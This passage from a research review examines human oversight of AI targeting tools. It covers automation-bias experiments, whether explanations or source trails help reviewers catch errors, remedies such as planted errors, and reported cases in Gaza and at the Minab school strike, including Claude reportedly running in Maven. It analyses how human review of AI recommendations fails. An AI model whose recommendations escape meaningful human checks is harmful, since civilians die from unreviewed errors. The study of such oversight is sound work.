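Horowitz and Kahn justified testing members of the public partly by arguing that people who identify aircraft in real security settings would have no reason to perform differently. Their later work with Samotin casts doubt on this. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

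In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the visible features of the aircraft. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rate of switching to it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but the adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the matched public sample.

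Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. West Point also surveyed its own cadets and gave them a small amount of course credit for taking part.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. This finding is doubtful. The design would give 236 cadets about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the researchers analysed 516, so they appear to have included rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI, where keeping the same answer is not a rejection of advice.

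The largest study with military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found no automation bias. Its two experiments used a replica of a real targeting tool. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less inclined to back a strike if the tool, rather than an intelligence officer, had supplied the information. The gap was wider when many civilians might die, but it disappeared when participants received more detail.

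In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticises legal scholars for assuming automation bias without evidence, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The criticism is fair, but a lower approval rate for the tool's recommendations does not show that reviewers catch errors, because someone who rejected recommendations at random would also approve fewer of them.

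Two smaller military studies give mixed results. In one, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Software that labelled objects on the screen had no significant effect in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. The robot was no more persuasive than the human, as 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer and 10 of the 21 with a human did. When the adviser then recommended the opposite,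 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

The experiments suggest that people defer most when they can't check the advice. Deference was highest in Holbrook's memory task, much lower when cadets could see the aircraft's features, and undetectable when Australian participants could see the scene clearly. The tasks and samples differ too much to prove this, but the confidence ratings within Holbrook's experiments also suggest it.

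Percentages from members of the public should therefore not be applied to professional analysts. The finding that uncertainty increases deference is more likely to apply to them, because a trained analyst who sees only a combined record is also uncertain. None of these experiments reproduced weeks of reviews at the pace reported from Gaza, or a superior waiting for the next target. Kahn and colleagues also did not test for omissions, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

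### What a reviewer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider human oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a more demanding standard than having a person approve each output. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

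Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise. Applied to the analyst who reviews the yard, they are:

- **Power to intervene.** The analyst can stop the nomination, and the officers above cannot simply route it around the objection.
- **Access to relevant information.** The analyst can open the image and the database entry, and knows what the tool tends to get wrong.
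- **Capacity.** Sterz and colleagues call this self-control, meaning that the reviewer is in charge of their own actions and is not, for example, exhausted. Gaube and colleagues add time and resources, which the organisation has to provide.
- **Motivation.** The analyst intends to do the job properly. This is harder if superiors praise speed and treat every rejection as a delay.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met. This is nearly true by definition, because one can always explain a missed error by saying that the reviewer lacked some information or was too tired. The conditions are more useful for finding out why review fails. For example, more information will not help analysts who have good access to sources but approve everything in seconds, and more time will not help much if they already have an hour but see only a score.

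Capacity and motivation also affect each other. Faas and colleagues gave groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The groups were small and the task was harmless, but an analyst who faces hundreds of nearly identical images may well react the same way.

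### Remedies aimed at the reviewer

Training is the most common proposal, and the West Point results give it some support. General lessons about AI may not be enough, and if the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found is real, a short introductory course could even make people trust AI more. Reviewers probably benefit more from practising on a particular tool's known mistakes, such as drilling rigs labelled as launchers. However, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. Training also cannot correct an organisation's own instructions. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's procedures could require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, and the resulting errors would not come from individual bias.

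A second reviewer helps only if they judge independently. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, 30 wrong ones pass the first reviewer. A second reviewer who also catches 40 per cent of errors would stop 12 of these and leave 18, but would mistakenly reject about 45 more correct recommendations. Reviewing the 932.5 approved recommendations for 20 minutes each would take 39 more people. If the second reviewer catches only 10 per cent of errors because they can see the first reviewer's approval, the same 39 people would stop three errors instead of 12.

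Hiding the first reviewer's decision and having the second reviewer judge before seeing the tool's output removes two sources of influence, but the reviewers may still share habits learned from the tool. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Two analysts who have used the same tool for a year may therefore make the same mistakes even without seeing its advice. A second reviewer who consults a different source, such as a recent ownership record, offers better protection against shared mistakes than one who looks at the same screen.

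Armed forces often never learn whether an approved target was correct, but supervisors can still test reviewers by planting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Adding 50 planted errors to the 1,000 recommendations would require two more reviewers. If the reviewers caught 20 of the 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 28 to 54 per cent. A unit would therefore need several days of results to notice anything but a large decline in the catch rate.

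Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, although none of the military experiments described here tested this. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, and supervisors need a dependable way to remove them before anyone acts on them. Supervisors could also plant scenes in which the tool has failed to mark a clinic, to measure how often reviewers miss the tool's omissions. A unit that tests only for bad recommendations may train its reviewers to concentrate on the yellow boxes and ignore the rest of the picture.

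Limiting reviewers' workload is the most direct remedy, because it protects the time that every other remedy requires. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend 20 minutes per recommendation can handle 240 a day. They could handle more if they spent less time on routine cases. For example, 1,000 recommendations would require 42 reviewers at 20 minutes each, but only 25 if 800 routine cases took five minutes each and 200 difficult ones took 40. That saving depends on sorting the cases correctly. If they were sorted by the tool's confidence score, reviewers would spend the least time on the mistakes with the highest scores.

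A limit also needs a rule for recommendations left unreviewed. If ten reviewers finish 240 and the other 760 lapse or wait, the army misses some real targets, and the commander can ask for more staff. If the 760 go forward marked "not reviewed", a commander under pressure may approve them, and at the original error rate about 38 of them would be wrong.

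## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

In the experiments on automation bias, people deferred most when they could not check the machine's advice. An explanation might give reviewers something to check, but it might also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, so that they catch fewer errors than reviewers who see only the recommendation.

### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

To tell these effects apart, researchers need to know how well people do alone, how well the tool does alone, how well people do with the tool, and how well they do when the tool also gives an explanation. Suppose analysts look at 200 images of trucks and decide whether each shows a rocket launcher. The tool's label is right for 160 images and wrong for 40. These results are invented:

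| | Trust in the tool (1 to 7) | Labels accepted | Tool's errors caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | – | – | – | 150 (75%) |
| Tool alone | – | 200 (100%) | 0 of 40 | 160 (80%) |
| Analysts with the tool | 4.6 | 160 (80%) | 24 of 40 | 168 (84%) |
| Analysts with the tool and an explanation | 5.5 | 182 (91%) | 10 of 40 | 162 (81%) |

Without the explanation, the analysts accept 144 of the 160 right labels and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. With it, they accept 152 right labels and 30 wrong ones. The explanation therefore prevents eight mistaken rejections but adds 14 mistaken acceptances. A supplier could truthfully report that analysts trust the explained tool more, accept more of its correct labels, and beat both the tool and the unaided analyst. Only a comparison of the last two rows shows that the explanation reduced the number of correct decisions, from 168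 to 162.

Recording people's answers before and after they see a tool's advice shows where a loss of accuracy arises. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining alerts about intrusions into drone systems. It uses this method to calculate how often people switch to the tool's answer when they were wrong and the tool was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the tool was wrong. A fall in the second rate suggests that people are abandoning correct judgements.

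Appropriate reliance is a debatable standard because nobody can tell whether the advice was right until the outcome is known. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. An unsure person who defers to this AI acts sensibly, even in the rare case where it is wrong. Fok and Weld would judge the strategy by what the person could expect at the time, much as lawyers judge a commander. This standard is fairer to individuals, but comparing two screen designs still requires counting the errors that reviewers catch with each.

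### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

In early studies, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI would have done better still without them. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI that was right 87.0 per cent of the time. When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they ignore what the explanation says.

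Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Accuracy was 89 per cent when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. Adding explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

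The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Explanations written by an expert did not lead to significantly better decisions than those generated by the software.

The researchers also tried showing people the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since someone who doubts an answer may not know the right one. A person reviewing strikes can often act usefully on doubt alone, such as by sending a drone back for another look. Experiments that force a choice between two answers do not measure this benefit.

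*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

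The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. When people were better, the combination did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with another team's experiments, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less often than the AI alone.

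These averages are limited evidence about review because they cover many kinds of explanation, and one useful kind could be hidden among several useless ones. Also, beating both the person and the tool is the most demanding of three standards for oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. A legally required reviewer can be worthwhile by meeting the less demanding standard of detecting errors. Still, the results suggest that an imagery analyst who knows what drilling rigs look like will protect the yard better than a novice with a good explanation.

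### Explanations from language models

The older experiments mostly used highlighted words or lists of influential features, which look like machine output. A language model can instead write an argument. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), at the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, tested such arguments in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In the study, 320 people recruited online judged from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

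None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. The neutral explanation made them follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. A further analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so people became worse at telling its good predictions from its bad ones. This matches the invented table, except that overall accuracy in the study stayed about the same.

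Extreme persuasion slowed people down considerably, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared. About 30 per cent of people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with 23 per cent when they saw a persuasive one, though this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers had newer models write explanations for the same cases. After comparing the texts and predictions, they do not expect a substantially different result.

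Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depends on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, answered again after seeing the AI's choice, and answered once more after seeing a heat map or a written explanation:

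| | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's choice | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People were more accurate when they saw the AI's choice, though no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, so a commander who asked a reviewer how sure they were would get an answer that was more reassuring than it should be.

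A second experiment divided 100 people into five groups and gave four of the groups an AI that was wrong on four puzzles in ten. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a written explanation found the right answer in 16.2 per cent of cases, and people who saw the AI's probability for every possible answer did so in 37.5 per cent. With 20 people in each group, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

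The researchers also calculated the results of a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its leading option was well ahead and the person's answer otherwise. Total accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent, but the share of AI errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent. An army that adopted such a rule for its accuracy would correct fewer of the tool's mistakes.

The third experiment gave a much better result for explanations. Eighty people answered logic questions from the law school test with help from ChatGPT-5, again on questions chosen so that it was wrong four times in ten:

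| What people saw | Right advice accepted | AI errors corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the model's own explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than the other groups did. They were the only group to score higher than the model's 60 per cent, but they still missed more than half of its errors. The groups were small, but the differences were large and statistically significant, so written explanations can help reviewers catch errors as well as persuade them to agree with the model.

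### Evidence from defence and intelligence

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded much of the early work through its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews the programme. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. The paper also concludes that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, nearly the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. It draws on many teams' separate experiments without pooling their data, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

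*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the most encouraging military result, though it is an older study. Thirty people planned missions for several unmanned vehicles with a software agent that recommended plans. Some screens showed only the plan, some added the agent's reasoning, and some added both its reasoning and its uncertainty. With more of this information, people accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. They could compare the agent's reasons with the commander's instructions, whereas a reviewer of the yard cannot do this with a red patch on a photograph. But the study was a small simulation, and planning a patrol is quite different from deciding whether a truck is a launcher.

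Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London interviewed intelligence analysts and officials about the information they want from AI tools. The findings help designers, but they do not show whether this information leads analysts to find more errors. Many of the experiments with the public show that people often rate an explanation highly even when it does not improve their decisions, so there is little reason to treat analysts' preferences as evidence of effectiveness.

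### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that these results conflict because an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They say most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer without making that answer easier to verify.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI outputs only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, one drawn path hardly helps, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two.

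Fok and Weld list results for 29 tasks from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanations made the answer verifiable in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people working with the AI did not beat both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations.

This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after other researchers had published the results, and the classification is not always obvious. They count written arguments for answers to law school logic questions as unverifiable, yet such arguments from ChatGPT-5 helped people with these questions. A reader can check an argument against the passage, at least if it is clearly written. Whether an explanation makes checking easier therefore depends on its content and its reader, and can't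 be determined from its format.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide a more direct test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, because they varied how hard it was to check the AI's advice and registered most of their predictions beforehand. Across five experiments, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent. Highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but they accepted fewer in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50.

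The same path written out as "left, up, right, up" did not help. It contained all the information in the highlighted line but took much more work to follow. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this view, reviewers who approve everything may be responding sensibly to superiors who praise speed, and a better explanation will help little until those superiors change what they reward.

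The maze experiments made errors unusually easy to spot. Whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers made its path cross a wall, so anyone who looked could see the mistake. An intelligence tool can be wrong even when its reasons are credible. For example, three accurate records may all point to the yard even though the army left last week.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to the tool's reasoning matters less than whether the reviewer can verify the answer. If a tool flagged the truck because of a shadow but points the analyst to new footage of soldiers loading rockets, the analyst can still confirm the target. Verification works less well for surveillance, where a judge also needs the explanation to be faithful. If the explanation leaves out that the freight broker's score came mainly from her home district, an analyst can verify every fact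 in it without learning that the service may have discriminated against her.

### A source trail compared with a heat map

Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to find the yard's ownership record, but a source trail lets the analyst open the database entry and see its date in ten seconds. A reviewer with 72 seconds has time for this check only with the trail. The trail makes this one check about 90 times faster, so by Fok and Weld's argument it should help.

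A heat map takes even less time to read, but the analyst must still decide whether the tube belongs to a launcher or a drilling rig. Fok and Weld accept that a heat map can expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they think this is rare. They also think an AI can be right when its explanation looks wrong, so a reviewer who rejects the label because of an odd map may miss a real target.

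A source trail is more useful for confirming a conclusion than for disproving it. An expired entry removes a reason to believe that the yard is military, but it doesn't show that the yard is civilian. Similarly, a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

The experiment that comes closest to testing a source trail is from fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. For each claim, people could click to see, on the same screen, two documents that the AI had used. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage.

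Almost everyone opened at least one document, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other websites to see the evidence, only 10 to 28 per cent clicked. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agency should put the original image or intercept on the reviewer's screen, not behind another login.

People accepted 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. The explanations did not significantly change either figure, but written explanations reduced the share of people who opened all the documents, from 83 per cent to 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. A fluent summary of the case against the yard could likewise make an analyst less likely to open the entry that shows its age.

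The experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions, because every group had them. It also did not test whether people can judge a source, because the researchers had removed the sources' names. Analysts would need to know who supplied a report. Some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability, and analysts might likewise be impressed by a trail full of precise coordinates and reference numbers, even if the informant had lied.

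### Judging before seeing the advice

Another way to make reviewers think is to have them answer before they see the tool's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. Some people got a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the suggestion.

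These three designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people follow correct suggestions less often. The main comparison pools the three designs, so it does not show the effect of an independent first judgement alone.

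A first judgement is also weak protection against deferring to the machine when the person has nothing to support it. Participants in Holbrook's drone simulation answered before the robot gave its opinion, but they had only a fading memory of what they had seen, and they usually changed their answers when it disagreed. An analyst who has written down that the tube looks like a drill, and can look at the image again, is much better able to defend that judgement.

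To use this method for the yard, an agency would show the analyst the image without the yellow box and ask what the truck is. It would have to mix in images the tool had not flagged, so that the analyst couldn't tell whether the tool had found something. If an unaided judgement takes 20 minutes, getting one for every tenth recommendation out of 1,000 would take about 33 hours, or a day's work for roughly four extra people. The agency would also learn how often its analysts abandon a correct judgement after seeing the tool's label.

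### Learning whether the tool was right

Explanations may be more useful to people who can learn from experience when to trust them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers used in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out whether each answer was correct. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

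People who had explanations but no such feedback did worse with the AI than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.31 standard deviations. Those who had both did better by 0.30, though plausible values ranged from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues say that experiments are needed to establish cause.

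Their measure also doesn't show what the explanations contributed. Bansal's participants received feedback after every answer. With explanations, they did better than they did alone and better than the AI, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's confidence. Marusich's participants also received feedback, but explanations did not make them more accurate, so feedback is not enough to make explanations help, though it may be necessary.

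Reviewers of strikes and watchlists seldom get feedback on their decisions, but deliberately planted errors could provide some. If supervisors tell analysts the next morning which false recommendations they approved, the analysts can learn what an explanation looks like when the tool is wrong. None of the experiments described here tested this with professional reviewers, but it would be easy to add to a system that already plants errors.

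### Gaps in the evidence

Nearly all these participants were members of the public who did unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars. Kahn and colleagues note that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. Even less of it concerns explanations. Professionals might use explanations better because they can recognise a bad reason, but they might also start ignoring explanations after seeing many of them. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but they did not examine targeting staff.

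These experiments also don't reproduce the time pressure that reviewers of targets may face. Warren's five minutes per claim is about four times the 72 seconds a reviewer might have for a target, and none of the experiments had a queue of further cases and an impatient superior. The maze research suggests that explanations that take effort to read will fail first under such pressure, though nobody has shown this for targeting.

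The error rates in these experiments are also unrealistic. The AI was wrong in 16 per cent of the cases in Bansal's review tasks, usually 20 per cent in the maze experiments, 40 per cent in two of Cohen's and 50 per cent in Warren's. A good targeting tool might be wrong 5 per cent of the time, so its reviewers would rarely see an error and might stop looking for them. A search for couriers among millions of phones could be wrong about 90 per cent of the people it flags, and its reviewers might start dismissing everyone it flags.

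Studying rare errors takes many hours of review, which gives researchers a practical reason to avoid it. Suppose a source trail raises the share of errors caught from 40 to 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 173 wrong recommendations in each of two groups. If the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, each group must review about 3,460 recommendations, which takes more than 1,150 hours at 20 minutes each. The actual number of reviews and hours would be higher, because cases reviewed by the same analyst are not independent.

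A realistic trial of whether explanations help reviewers catch errors is too large for a university laboratory but feasible for an army that runs large exercises. The army could randomly assign analysts to screens with or without the sources behind each recommendation, plant errors at a realistic rate, and count the wrong recommendations each group approves. No armed force or security agency appears to have published such a trial from live targeting or surveillance.

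## Human approval in recent military operations

Without published trials, outsiders have to learn how people review AI recommendations in wartime from journalists, anonymous officials and groups that count civilian deaths. These sources mostly notice recommendations that went wrong, so they cannot establish any tool's error rate. They can sometimes show at what stage a mistake was made and which checks failed to catch it.

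### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

+972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, described two Israeli targeting tools in articles from November 2023 and April 2024. The Gospel proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender proposes people. Six intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had identified 37,000 potential targets, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm in war.

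The officers said staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand early in the war and judged about 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. Reviewers often confirmed only that the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters are men. One officer, whom Airwars also quotes, spent 20 seconds on each target and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

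One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes per name, the review would take more than 12,000 hours, or about 15 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. An army might well struggle to spare 100 analysts in the first weeks of a war, but the number of names alone does not rule out longer reviews.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have removed only the women among them. The figure is not a count of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and its strikes also killed people whom Lavender had never named. The officers said that commanders would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior fighter, so a strike on one wrongly listed person could kill many others.

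The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent because of sampling error alone. They presumably compared each name with the army's other intelligence, which would not reveal a mistake that all the sources shared. The error rate also depends on the score required to put a person on the list, so a commander who lowered that threshold to get more targets could no longer rely on the earlier check.

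The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The military acknowledges using the Gospel, and in 2023 it described the goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person.

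The denial and the officers' accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because reviewers can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. The army could largely settle the matter by publishing logs of which documents reviewers opened and for how long. A match between the Gospel's recommendation and a person's conclusion is reassuring only if the person identified the target separately.

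Explanations would have exposed only some of the errors that the officers described. Lavender reportedly flagged people who were using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. An explanation that a man's score came from a phone linked to Hamas would have correctly described how the tool scored him, even if he had bought the phone second-hand. A source trail with the date of the last call tying the phone to the fighter could have raised a doubt. Lavender also reportedly flagged police and civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters. To catch that mistake, a reviewer would need a record of the person's job, which might not be among the tool's sources, and twenty seconds is too short to check either the job or the call date.

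### The school in Minab

US databases listed a site in Minab, a town in southern Iran, as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of the Iranian military. An elementary school had occupied one of its buildings for years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 am. The provincial governor said missiles hit the school an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

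Counts of the dead range from about 150 to at least 175, the figure in *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026). Airwars (2026) lists at least 157 killed and 95 wounded in a record last updated in October. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry.

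It is unclear how the site came to be on the strike list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who thought it had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not known fixed sites. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be right, because Maven can propose a strike on a place that analysts entered in a database long before.

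Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but Defense One reports that Claude did not recommend targets. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets in the first days.

People had several chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti reports that military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and that reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had looked odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Albergotti's interviewees did not know whether anyone asked. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence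 behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that no commander should think of skipping it on the first day of a campaign. According to The Decoder's summary of that newspaper's reporting, it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

The failure began in 2019, when an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building more than once without updating its entry, and the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. More recent pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according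 to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

### Who or what failed in Minab

In March, officials and former officials blamed people for the strike on the school. Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, and Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause and called the strike "human error in wartime". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary military assessment that already complicated this account. The assessment attributed the error to outdated intelligence maps, but also found that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

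In September, Bloomberg reported on the internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarizes Bloomberg's report. According to that summary, officials involved in the review named four factors that contributed to the strike: flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The cuts had affected the office responsible for protecting civilians, and the military had relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. The article's headline overstates these findings, since AI is only one of the four factors.

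The March and September explanations are largely consistent. People failed to update the entry, and software could then use the old entry in a recommendation. With fewer staff to question it, the recommendation was less likely to be rejected. Albergotti's claim about what AI would have noticed is plausible for software that compares recent images, but a tool that doesn't check the database will repeat its errors faster than analysts could.

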